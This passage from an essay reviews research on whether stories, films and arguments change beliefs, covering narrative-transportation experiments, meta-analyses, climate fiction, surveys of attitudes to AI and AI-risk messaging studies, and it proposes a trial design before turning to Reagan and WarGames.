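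The fourth experiment is better evidence, because Green and Brock changed how absorbed people were. About 165 students read "Two Were Left", a three-page story about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe. The boy makes a knife to kill the dog but can't bring himself to do it. He throws the knife away, and its glint attracts a pilot who rescues them both. Some students read normally, while others had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader. The students looking for hard words scored 59 for absorption, against 64 for the normal readers. They also agreed less with statements about loyalty and friendship, averaging 4.65 on a seven-point scale against 4.86. Students who had read an unrelated story, or none, averaged 4.50, so looking for hard words removed more than half of the story's effect.

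The readers who hunted for words also remembered slightly less of the plot. When Green and Brock controlled for this using scores on a short quiz, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, but it remained significant when they used another measure of comprehension. Absorption is still the most likely cause, but the evidence for it is weaker than the theory's fame suggests.

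### Does it matter that the story is invented?

Green and Brock also varied what they told readers about the story's origin. Some students saw a heading that described "Murder at the Mall" as a newspaper report, and others saw it described as a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. The heading didn't consistently affect how absorbed students were or what they believed afterwards.

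About a third of the students in each of those experiments could not correctly say afterwards whether the story was true, which weakens this result. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock had students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading, and then told them the right answer. Nearly all of the students remembered it, but the label still made no difference.

So a novelist probably loses little by admitting that a story is invented. But both stories in these experiments were plausible, and one was true. A novelist writing about superintelligence has to overcome readers' suspicion that it is impossible. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students who read about a gay man at a college fraternity reunion, the more absorbed readers also found the story more realistic. Absorption could make a story seem more realistic, or realism could help readers become absorbed.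 If realism does help, readers who find superintelligence absurd may never become absorbed enough for the story to affect them.

### What else might be going on

Absorption might work by reducing counterarguing, or thinking up objections to a message while taking it in. People object readily to advertisements and editorials because they know someone is trying to convince them. A reader who wants to find out what happens next has less reason to stop and object. In their second experiment, Green and Brock asked 69 students to go back through "Murder at the Mall" and circle anything that rang false. The more absorbed half averaged about four circles each, and the less absorbed half averaged between ten and eleven.

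That fits the theory, but noticing a false note may also make a reader stop being absorbed. If absorbed readers with many objections changed their beliefs as much as those with few, that would count against the theory, but the experiment was too small to test this. Students who enjoy hard thinking found no more false notes than the others and were no less persuaded, though one might expect them to resist a story better.

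Green and Brock also asked students to list the thoughts they had while reading. The students wrote things like "Horrifying" and hardly ever argued for or against the beliefs the story implied. Perhaps they didn't notice that there was a claim to object to, rather than holding back objections. If so, an author who stops the plot for two pages so that a scientist can explain alignment gives up some of the advantage of fiction.

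A third explanation is identification, in which a reader takes on a character's point of view and feels what happens to that character. The character then persuades the reader as a trusted speaker would. On this account, readers who feel close to a character should change their beliefs more than readers who don't, even if both find the story equally gripping. Green and Brock measured how much students liked the characters, which is slightly different from identification. Students who were more absorbed in the story liked Katie and her sibling more, but this liking helped explain only one of the four beliefs tested, that crime doesn't pay. This is evidence against liking as a general explanation, but weaker evidence against identification, since a reader can see events from an unpleasant character's point of view.

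The fourth explanation concerns memory and doesn't require the reader to be absorbed in the story. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and a story supplies a vivid one. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) describes a 1994 experiment on carjacking in which some people got accurate figures and others got descriptions of particular incidents. The descriptions distorted people's picture of the crime, and the distortion was greater after a week than at first.

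There are no statistics on superintelligence and no real cases of it, so the examples that come to mind are nearly all fictional. This should make fiction unusually influential, but Vicsek and Pinter's Budapest students give some reason to doubt this, since they could picture a machine uprising without expecting one. An example that comes easily to mind may change people's estimates of how likely an event is only if it seems to be an example of something real.

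The last explanation, cultivation, holds that over years of viewing, people come to think the world resembles what they see on screen. Its supporters point to many studies in which people who watched more television violence were more afraid of becoming victims of crime. But heavy viewers differ from other people in many ways. If the link vanished when researchers compared viewers of the same age, income and neighborhood, the theory would have little support left. If cultivation is real, a single novel about AI matters much less than the hundreds of similar stories its readers already know, and an author with a different message is working against all of them.

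### Does the effect grow or fade?

Most persuasion wears off, but Appel and Richter thought that fiction's effect on beliefs might grow stronger over time, because readers remember what a story contained but forget that they got it from a story. Psychologists call this delayed increase a sleeper effect. To look for it, Appel and Richter gave students in Cologne a 19-page story, "The Kidnapping", in which the characters make claims about the real world in passing. Some of these claims were true and some were false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The story had two versions, and each claim that was true in one was false in the other. A control group read a story that contained none of the claims.

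Half of the 81 participants answered questions about the facts immediately, and the other half answered two weeks later. Compared with the control group, the false statements lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale among those asked immediately and by 0.61 points among those asked later. The true statements had no significant effect at either time, presumably because people already believed them.

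Psychologists often cite this result, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Different people answered at the two times, with only about 29 readers of "The Kidnapping" in each group. Only the gap between the effects of true and false statements grew significantly, and some of that growth came from the true ones. The rise from 0.34 to 0.61 could be chance, given the margins of error. Appel and Richter also didn't check whether readers had forgotten where they got the information. They suggest a good test, which is to remind people of the story just before they answer. If forgetting the source causes the growth, the reminder should undo it.

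The experiment also concerned incidental facts that few people think about from week to week. Beliefs about a public controversy are different because people keep hearing about it from other sources after they stop reading.

### How big is the effect?

In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled studies that compared people given a story with people in a control condition, to estimate the average effect. The correlation between getting the story and agreeing with it was 0.17 for beliefs (37 studies, 7,376 people), 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions, and 0.23 for behavior, which only five studies measured. They got mixed results on whether it mattered that a story was fictional.

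*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and larger analysis of 77 experimental comparisons with 24,380 people. It included films, television, radio dramas and podcasts but no printed stories, and its search for studies stopped at the end of 2020. Compared with an unrelated message or no message, stories had an average persuasive effect of 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). The effect was 0.32 for beliefs, 0.28 for attitudes and 0.21 for behavior.

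If people's answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 means that about 59 of 100 people who saw a story would be above the average for people who saw none. Without the story, 50 of them would be. The story therefore moves about nine people in a hundred from below that average to above it. Most of those nine will have moved only a little, and few will have changed their minds altogether. Braddock and Dillard's figure for beliefs would put about 63 in a hundred above the average.

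These averages may still overstate fiction's effect. In laboratories, where people have to sit and watch, Rahmani and colleagues found an effect of 0.32, or about 63 people in a hundred. In field experiments, which are closer to ordinary life, the effect was 0.11, or about 54 in a hundred, and the margin of error included zero. The field experiments also covered different subjects in different countries, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. But the lower figure is probably the better guide for a novelist, whose readers are at home with their phones beside them.

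Pooled results can also mislead if journals publish the studies that found an effect and reject the rest. One sign of this publication bias is that small studies report bigger effects than large ones, because a small study needs a big effect to reach statistical significance. Rahmani and colleagues found essentially no such pattern, and they had also searched unpublished dissertations. This is reassuring, although the test can't detect every way researchers favor positive results. Braddock and Dillard's abstract mentions no such check.

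Printed stories may be less persuasive than filmed ones. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 people and found a correlation of only 0.063, equivalent to about 55 people in a hundred. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. However, a short text about a medical test is very different from a novel, and Green and Brock got their results with print. The longest text in any of the reading experiments described here was 19 pages, so the effect of a whole novel is largely a guess.

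Rahmani and colleagues also compared stories with factual messages that contained the same information. The stories were more persuasive by 0.23 standard deviations, but with only 14 comparisons the true difference could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.6. The estimate is also odd because it is almost as large as the advantage of a story over no message at all. If both figures were right, the factual messages would have had almost no effect. It is safest to conclude that nobody yet knows whether a story persuades better than a plain account of the same facts.

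Statistics and stories may suit different aims. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention*, another meta-analysis of health research, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Its explanation is that beliefs and attitudes depend more on thinking, and intentions more on feeling. If so, a novel would be better at getting someone to act on a danger than at convincing them that it exists.

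Many people worry about AI but rank it below other problems, so it is particularly important to know whether a story can make people give the issue higher priority. Only four of the studies that Rahmani and colleagues pooled measured a story's effect on how people prioritized an issue. The average effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### The example of climate fiction

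Climate fiction is the nearest parallel to fiction about advanced AI. Its writers also describe a danger that is largely in the future and hard to picture, and many of them hope to influence politics. Researchers have asked its readers what they thought of it.

Schneider-Mayerson (2018), in *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, surveyed 161 Americans who had read at least one of 19 works and compared them with a random sample of 205 people from the same online workforce. The readers were younger, with 62% aged 18 to 34 against 39% of the comparison group. Half of the readers were liberal and 17% conservative, while the comparison group was 40% liberal and 30% conservative. 72% of readers were worried about climate change at least a fair amount, against 57% of the comparison group. The books could have caused some of that extra worry, but they can't easily explain the age difference, so selection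 clearly plays a part. As Schneider-Mayerson writes in Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, the subject is clear from the back covers, and most skeptics never pick the books up.

A well-known author can attract readers who might not otherwise choose a book on the subject. Of the 14 people who answered questions about Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior*, 12 chose it partly because they had read Kingsolver before. Personal recommendations accounted for 44% of readers, while only 2.5% had read the book for a class. Readers may be easier to reach with fiction about AI, since Democrats and Republicans differ less about AI than about climate change.

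Readers mostly said the books had made it easier to picture a danger they already believed in. A teacher in North Carolina wrote that *Flight Behavior* hadn't changed her opinion but had given her "a concrete example of the potential consequences." Others thought about things they had never considered, such as what happens to butterflies. Some were unmoved, including an accountant who found anything in fiction over the top. These readers were describing their own reactions, sometimes to books they had read years before, and people are often wrong about what influenced them.

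Schneider-Mayerson later studied readers of a single novel, Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Water Knife*, which is set in a parched American Southwest. The study, discussed in Brady's *An Interview with Author and Scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson*, looked at readers' awareness of climate injustice and their view of climate migrants. Conservative and moderate readers tended to identify with a ruthless rich man rather than with the poor migrant, and many took away the lesson that you can't trust anyone. If readers do absorb a story's message by identifying with a character, an author can't be sure which character they will choose.

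Films reach people who would never buy a novel about the climate. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed Americans after the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a disaster film in which the climate collapses within days. People who had seen it were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't. But they had chosen to see it, so they may have been more worried already, and we can't tell from a single comparison how long any effect lasted.

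Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction* describes an experiment, published in 2020, in which Schneider-Mayerson, Leiserowitz and four colleagues had people read one of two short stories. One was a bleak story by Bacigalupi set in a future drought, and the other was a realistic story by Helen Simpson set on an airplane. They chose Americans who were concerned or cautious about climate change, but neither alarmed nor dismissive. Both stories made readers more worried and more inclined to expect disasters, poverty and harm to themselves. Absorption in the story partly explained many of these effects, and identification with the characters sometimes did too.

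Literary Hub's *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction* reports that the effects were small and no longer statistically significant a month later. The researchers expect a novel's effect to last longer than a short story's, which is reasonable but untested. They also recommend repeated messages from different sources, which fits cultivation theory.

Appel and Richter found the opposite, but the wider evidence mostly suggests that the effects of stories fade over time. Rahmani and colleagues found similar average effects in studies that measured people immediately and in studies that waited, sometimes for months, but those were different studies of different stories. In almost all the studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects, the effect declined, though in some it lasted more than a year.

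A brief change can be enough if the person does something lasting, such as donating money, before it wears off. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* reports an experiment with 1,085 British adults. Some got a climate story as text, audio or animation, while others read scientific information or an unrelated story. The main finding was that the videos can increase donations.

### Do Harms's reasons hold up?

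Harms gave several reasons to expect fiction to change minds better than argument does. The best supported is that stories hold people's attention. Rahmani and colleagues point out that participants in several experiments enjoyed stories more than factual versions. In one, viewers found a drama about detecting cervical cancer more interesting than an instructional film. The researchers suggest that fiction's main advantage may be that it reaches a larger and more varied audience, rather than that it is better at persuading people who are already watching. This is still a conjecture, because none of the experiments they pooled both compared stories with factual messages and let people choose whether to watch.

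Harms also says readers are less defensive with a story. The Pinocchio task supports this for readers who are already absorbed. But if lower defenses made a big difference, stories should clearly beat factual messages in direct comparisons, and so far they don't. Harms adds that politics affects people's choice of stories much less than their choice of arguments, but the climate fiction surveys suggest it still matters a good deal. Conservatives made up 17% of the readers, well below their share of the comparison group, though more than one might expect for novels about climate change.

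Another of Harms's reasons is that people remember feelings and jokes when they don't remember statistics. The carjacking experiment supports the point about memory, but a memorable story isn't necessarily convincing, and in the health research statistics influenced beliefs more than stories did. The claim that specific detail makes a story feel more probable rests on the conjunction fallacy, a well-known error in judging probabilities, and applies at least as much to forecasts as to novels.

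An author can also stipulate a disputed fact, and none of these experiments directly tested the effect of doing so. Readers may well understand a danger better after seeing it play out in a novel. That doesn't mean they will also think the premise is likely, and an honest author might prefer that the novel not convince them of it.

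## Do stories about AI change attitudes to AI?

Experiments with stories about a drought or a murder in a mall don't show whether stories about AI change what people think of AI. Most of the direct evidence comes from surveys that ask people how much science fiction they watch and how they feel about the technology. If fans like AI more than other people do, films may have made them like it more, or they may have already liked technology and picked films about it. Another factor, such as age, could also explain both, if younger people watch more science fiction and are keener on new inventions.

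Researchers usually deal with age and similar differences by comparing people who are alike in those respects. This removes only the influence of things they measured, and surveys rarely record how much people liked gadgets as children. Interviewing the same people twice is better because it shows whose attitudes changed in between. Even that can mislead if fans would have changed their minds anyway, perhaps because they are the first to try new products.

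### What surveys of viewers have found

One of the more careful surveys found no overall link between watching science fiction and supporting AI. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. They allowed for politics, education, religion and other differences, and found that people who watched a lot of science fiction were no more or less supportive than people who watched little. The amount people watched also didn't predict how their attitudes changed over the six months.

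Viewers differed, though. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support in the fall was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among those who never followed the news about technology, the two groups were almost level. However, fans who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues scored lower (1.77) than fans who never did (2.65).

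Brewer and colleagues suggest that positive news coverage made the friendly machines in films seem plausible and the menacing ones exaggerated. Of the 114 news stories from 2020 they examined, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger that could get out of control. They also suggest that people prefer to talk about the menacing machines. Both ideas are guesses, since the survey didn't record which films people had watched or what they said about them. These patterns, along with a similar one for news and conversation, explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's later attitudes. If the guess about news is right, the link between fandom and support should have weakened in 2026, after a summer of reports about rogue AI agents.

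Respondents to the same survey gave the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 (under 2%) named *The Terminator* or Skynet. "Robots" was a far more common answer. Support for AI was lower among people who first thought of a danger, but not among those who first thought of a film.

Older viewers may even find robot films reassuring. Penn State's *Hooray Hollywood robots* describes a survey of 379 adults aged 60 to 86, who listed up to three films they remembered that had a robot in them. Those who listed more films liked robots more, whatever the robots in the films were like, according to Mental Floss' *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*, and *The Terminator* was among the films listed most often. However, all 379 remembered at least one film, so there were no non-viewers for comparison, and a person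 who finds robots interesting will probably remember more films about them. People who sympathized with a film robot, such as WALL-E, also felt warmer towards robots in general, but someone who already likes robots will find it easier to sympathize with one.

In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered questions about mind uploading, which would copy a person's mind into a computer, and terraforming, which would make other planets habitable. Neither technology exists, so, as with superintelligence, people had no experience to judge by. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for mind uploading was about 0.9 points higher among people who watched science fiction nearly every day than among people who seldom watched it. For terraforming, the gap was about 0.5 points. Both gaps are adjusted for age, politics and several other differences.

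Absorption in science fiction seemed to explain the gap for terraforming but not for mind uploading. However, people who rarely watched science fiction automatically scored zero on absorption, so the score partly measures how much they watched. The participants also answered only once, so we can't tell whether the viewing or the attitudes came first. Probably few people take up science fiction because they already want to upload their minds, but many take it up because they like the idea of the future.

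### Why some viewers look keen and others look worried

People can support a technology and worry about it at the same time. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,035 American adults about programs that generate images. Frequent viewers of science fiction scored about 0.4 points higher than infrequent viewers on a five-point measure of support for AI art. They also scored about 0.2 points higher on a measure of belief that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. Across the whole sample, the two measures were almost unrelated. A study that used only one of them would have missed that frequent viewers were both more supportive and more worried.

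Viewers in that survey also held stronger positive and negative opinions, and people who followed technology news showed the same mix of support and worry. This fits the idea that a general interest in technology explains much of the link, since people who think about AI a lot have more opinions about it, both favorable and unfavorable.

It also matters which technology is involved. Someone can want a household robot but object to a drone that chooses its own targets, and the surveys that found reservations among viewers tended to ask about more alarming machines. Frightening films can also create interest in what they warn about. *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film about virtual reality, generated enthusiasm for developing the technology.

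The surveys are also vague about what people watched. A single question about "science fiction shows" covers both the helpful android in *Star Trek* and Skynet. By contrast, *Great Expectations?*, a 2019 survey about social robots, listed 16 films and series with robots and asked people which they had seen, how well they remembered them and whether each main robot struck them as good or bad. Answers like these would at least let a researcher check whether fans of friendly robots differ from fans of hostile ones.

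A harder problem is that people who never watch science fiction still know a good deal about it. Only 15 of the 60 Budapest students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed said they liked science fiction, but about a third of all 60 used film titles as shorthand for a bad future, so at least a few of those who did weren't fans. If jokes, memes and stock photos spread the films' ideas to everyone, the films could influence viewers and non-viewers alike and leave them with similar attitudes. The lack of an overall link in the 2020 survey therefore doesn't prove that films have no effect.

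### Experiments with film robots

Only an experiment can get around self-selection, because the researcher, not the viewer, decides who sees what. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, used one to examine a common complaint about the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. Its opponents say that campaigners scare the public by calling the weapons "killer robots". In a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, described in an article for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter tested whether the phrase changed people's attitudes to the weapons. They also asked everyone which of a list of hit science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards.

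The phrase "killer robots" made no significant difference to people's opposition to the weapons. People who had seen a lot of the films opposed the weapons more. Asking the film question first made no significant difference across the whole sample, but it strengthened opposition among the most dedicated fans. When people explained their fears in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

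Young and Carpenter's experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the public's fear of these weapons owes little to films. They randomized when people thought about the films, not which films they had watched, so the result shows that a reminder makes dedicated fans draw on what they have seen, but not whether the films turned those fans against the weapons in the first place. Seeing a list of titles is also very weak exposure to fiction, so its failure to affect anyone else is little evidence of how watching a whole film would affect them.

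Brewer and colleagues' survey about image generators included an experiment with a similar result. Seeing a tweet in which an artist was "extremely concerned" about the programs lowered participants' support for AI art by about 0.3 points compared with seeing no tweet. The drop was larger among those who watched more science fiction, perhaps because they know more examples of technology going wrong and a warning brings these to mind. A tweet that gave both sides had no detectable effect.

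Pictures of machines from films seem to have the most effect when they match the message. In a 2021 experiment that Brewer and colleagues describe, participants saw either menacing machines such as Skynet or friendly helper robots, along with a text that presented AI as either progress or a danger. Support was highest among those who saw the friendly robots and the optimistic text, and lowest among those who saw the menacing machines and the pessimistic text. This may partly reassure researchers who dislike seeing a Terminator above an article about their work, since the picture's effect depends on what the article says. However, the experiment tested pictures, so its results may not apply to stories.

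In *Meaning Through Fiction*, the psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a film without one, and took measurements at two points. People who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots. Those with a clearer understanding also tended to connect such robots more closely with themselves.

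The random assignment shows that the film caused the clearer understanding, but not that the understanding caused the feeling of connection, because something else about those participants might explain both. The understanding may also be wrong, since a humanoid robot on screen is usually a human actor and a poor guide to real robots. Still, the experiment suggests that a film can make a strange technology feel familiar as well as frightening, which may be a problem for an author who wants readers to find superintelligence alien.

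### Tests of news and arguments

Researchers have tested factual warnings about AI more often than fictional ones. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of existential risks. Georgiadis ran ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. Each group read or watched one item and answered the same questions before and after. The items were all nonfiction and included a CNN segment, a Vox explainer, a video about Elon Musk's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and several newspaper articles.

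In a study by Georgiadis, people's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they watched videos or read articles. Videos raised the estimates more than articles did. Georgiadis also asked people to list the events most likely to cause extinction, and about 40% mentioned AI for the first time or moved it up their list.

These figures probably overstate the effect. Everyone who answered the questions twice saw a warning in between, so we can't tell how much of the rise the warning caused. Participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find, and answering the first set of questions may have made them think harder about AI. The scoring of the lists also counted a move up as a success but a move down as no effect, so if some people gave a slightly different answer each time, the upward changes would still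 count as successes.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more news and opinion items on 350 Americans. Concern about AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 1.5 points after pieces from *The Economist* and CNN and by 0.7 after a Fox News video. The average estimate of extinction risk rose by 11 percentage points after a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for shutting AI development down, and by about 4 after another *Time* article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy. Only 50 people read each article, so some of the gap may be chance, but it is still a reason not to judge a whole form of writing by one example.

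Neither study measured whether the effects lasted. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but we can't infer from it that the effects of these articles did.

Public opinion also changes without researchers' intervention. The Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name three possible causes of extinction, and the share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in its latest survey (*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*). The Observatory calls this a rough measure. But a filmmaker who had surveyed one audience in December 2025 and another in the fall of 2026 could have credited a film with a ten-point rise that would have happened without it.

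Other tests suggest that arguments have a smaller effect than the Observatory found. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* summarizes a survey of about 570 people. When they read arguments for AI risk without counterarguments, their estimates of existential risk rose by 1.3% on average. When they also read counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. Whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button affected their first estimate and how much it changed, so small differences between studies may come from how people entered their answers.

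An argument can also contain a little story. Wilson tested a three-minute explainer about superintelligence built on an analogy with a young businessperson. Afterwards, 52% of readers had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These percentages don't compare readers with people who had read something else. They also don't show whether the analogy caused the change or a plain explanation would have worked as well.

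Fear alone may not be enough to win support for regulation. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, reports a study in which 1,200 Americans received messages about existential risk with different emotional appeals. Fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for how serious people thought the risk was. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important for gaining their support for it. A writer who wants readers to support regulation might therefore do well to include it in the plot.

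Research has found little support for the worry, raised at the Royal Society's workshops, that killer robots distract people from existing problems. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe didn't draw attention away from present harms. A headline takes only a few seconds to read, though, so a film could still crowd out other concerns.

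### Has anyone compared a story, a scenario and an argument?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly gives people a story, a scenario or an argument about AI risk and compares the results, or to have run one on readers of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that puts dates on a race to build superintelligence, or on audiences of the technology films of fall 2026. A few experiments come close.

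*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, has nearly the right design to answer this question. Field randomly gave each expert one of four passages: an argument by Stuart Russell; an older warning about technology in general by the computer scientist Bill Joy; an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that Field chose for its vivid picture of the near future; or a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

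The study had only about 28 readers per passage, so it was likely to detect a difference between the passages' effects on opinion only if that difference was roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. That is about three times the average effect of a story in other research. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Field's main findings concern what the experts already knew and believed. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Experts who knew least about such ideas also worried least, though this may be because people who worry read more about them.

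A date alone doesn't seem to alarm people. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, randomly assigned Americans to read short texts that gave different dates for the arrival of job-threatening AI. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that readers came to expect automation somewhat sooner, but their views on policy hardly changed. Those given an early date weren't significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. The researchers call such beliefs "stubborn". This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a date will make readers take a forecast more seriously, although the short texts had no characters or plot to hold their attention.

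People may respond more to an account of the future when it is about them. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI tool that gives each person a personalized account of how a policy risk could unfold. Other participants read an ordinary short text about the same risk or got a placebo. On satellite cybersecurity, the personalized account shifted attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the ordinary text and 0.67 compared with the placebo. On science funding, the shifts were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 shift could be due to chance. The ordinary text therefore did little better than the placebo on satellites and no better on science funding.

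The researchers' tentative explanation is that people had more settled opinions about science funding than about satellites. Political ideology accounted for about six times as much of the variation in people's views on funding as in their views on satellites. Beliefs about superintelligence may be closer to the satellite case, since few people follow a party line on it, but two topics are too few to be sure. A novelist can't write a different book for each reader, but giving a character a familiar job might have some of the same effect.

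*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports the smallest of these experiments, which involved 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. About half imagined being the US president as advisers reported a Chinese breakthrough in AI. All 42 then estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate in four ways. Imagining the scenario may have raised the estimates. If this holds up, picturing a crisis can make people more hopeful about avoiding one, but with about 21 people in each group the result could easily be a fluke.

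### A trial that would settle the matter

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) argue that psychologists should run more experiments on simulated futures, in which people experience different versions of an imagined technology and researchers record what they think and do. Rahwan and his colleagues suspect that many scientists avoid this work because of serious threats to its validity. One threat is that people may react differently to a technology in an experiment than they would if it were real. They suggest that more immersive methods could help. This problem is smaller in studies of whether a story changes people's current views, because the participants are responding to a real story.

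A good trial would begin with one set of claims about how AI could escape human control. Writers would turn it into a short novel, a scenario with dated events and an argument, each taking an evening or two to read. Three groups would each read one of these, and a fourth would read an equally long story that has nothing to do with AI. Each form would need several versions by different writers, so that the result doesn't depend on how well one person writes. The two *Time* articles show how much pieces in the same magazine can differ.

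The researchers would recruit people for a study of reading, without mentioning AI. Weeks before the reading, they would ask for people's views on AI among questions on many other subjects. They would also ask which kind of text each person would choose, but assign the texts at random. This would show whether a story changes the attitudes of people who would not have chosen to read it. The analysis would have to include everyone who stopped partway through, because those who finish are a self-selected audience.

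Researchers could measure attention by asking people to name the most important problems facing the country, and belief by asking how likely an AI catastrophe is and how it would come about. Asking how it would come about matters because a reader could become more worried without learning anything, or could learn the wrong thing. Researchers could measure attitudes with questions about specific laws, and action by letting people give part of their payment to a charity or send a message to a politician. They would repeat all these measures after one month and after six months.

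The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, it would need about 15.7/*d*² people in each group. The average effect of stories in the largest recent analysis was 0.24, which would take about 270 people per group to detect. The average in field experiments was 0.11, which would take about 1,300. In the 2020 survey about AI, 38% of the participants didn't come back after six months. With similar losses, the trial would have to start with about 2,100 people per group, or 8,400 across four groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that, but asked them to read headlines rather than a novel.

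The most useful result would be how the story compared with the argument. If the story made people more concerned without changing how likely they thought a catastrophe was, a novelist could hope to get people's attention but would need someone else to supply the evidence. If the two worked equally well on people who had to read them, but far more people would have chosen the story, fiction's advantage would be that it reaches more people. If the argument did better on every measure six months later, anyone hoping to change minds would have little reason to write a novel instead of an essay.

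Films in cinemas need a different design because researchers can't control who sees them. A researcher could offer free tickets to a random half of a large group and later compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they saw the film. Suppose 50% of people offered a ticket see the film and 10% of the others do. The offer has then raised attendance by 40 percentage points. If average concern about AI is 0.04 standard deviations higher in the whole group offered tickets, the film's effect on people who went because of the offer is 0.04 divided by 0.40, or 0.1 standard deviations.

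Detecting such a small difference between the two halves would take almost 20,000 people. Even so, the study would cost far less than making the film. *Artificial*, the drama about OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, due for release at Christmas, would be a convenient film to start with, although it might change attitudes to Altman more than attitudes to AI.

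## Have novels and films changed what powerful people did?

A film can change policy by influencing a single viewer, such as a president, even though researchers may need thousands of viewers to detect its effect on public opinion. Essays on the power of fiction rely heavily on such examples, especially Ronald Reagan watching *WarGames*.

Such claims are easy to make, because anyone who searches a science fiction fan's past for the origin of a policy will probably find several candidates. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles with lasers and other weapons. Harms suggests that the plan owed something to *Murder in the Air*, a 1940 spy film starring Reagan that features a similar weapon, but admits that this may be a coincidence. In MEL Magazine's oral history *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*,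 the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston instead credits the science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. Bankston adds that some people trace the idea to giant domes in the John Carter of Mars books, which Reagan read as a boy.

Three questions help to separate influence from resemblance:

- Who reported the influence, and when? The best witness was there, wrote it down at the time and had nothing to gain from the story.
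- Was the decision already under way? Officials often work on a policy for months or years before a president signs it, so a film that the president saw near the end can't have started the work.
- What would probably have happened without the story? It may have caused the decision, brought it forward or changed a detail, or it may only have given someone a good anecdote.

The same questions apply to newer claims, such as those about Vice President JD Vance and *AI 2027*.

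### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager dials into the main computer of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. He thinks he has found a new game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote the film with Walter Parkes, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. Shortly before the film's release, Lasker spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade, called her office the next day and arranged a screening at Camp David. President Reagan watched the film there on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened.

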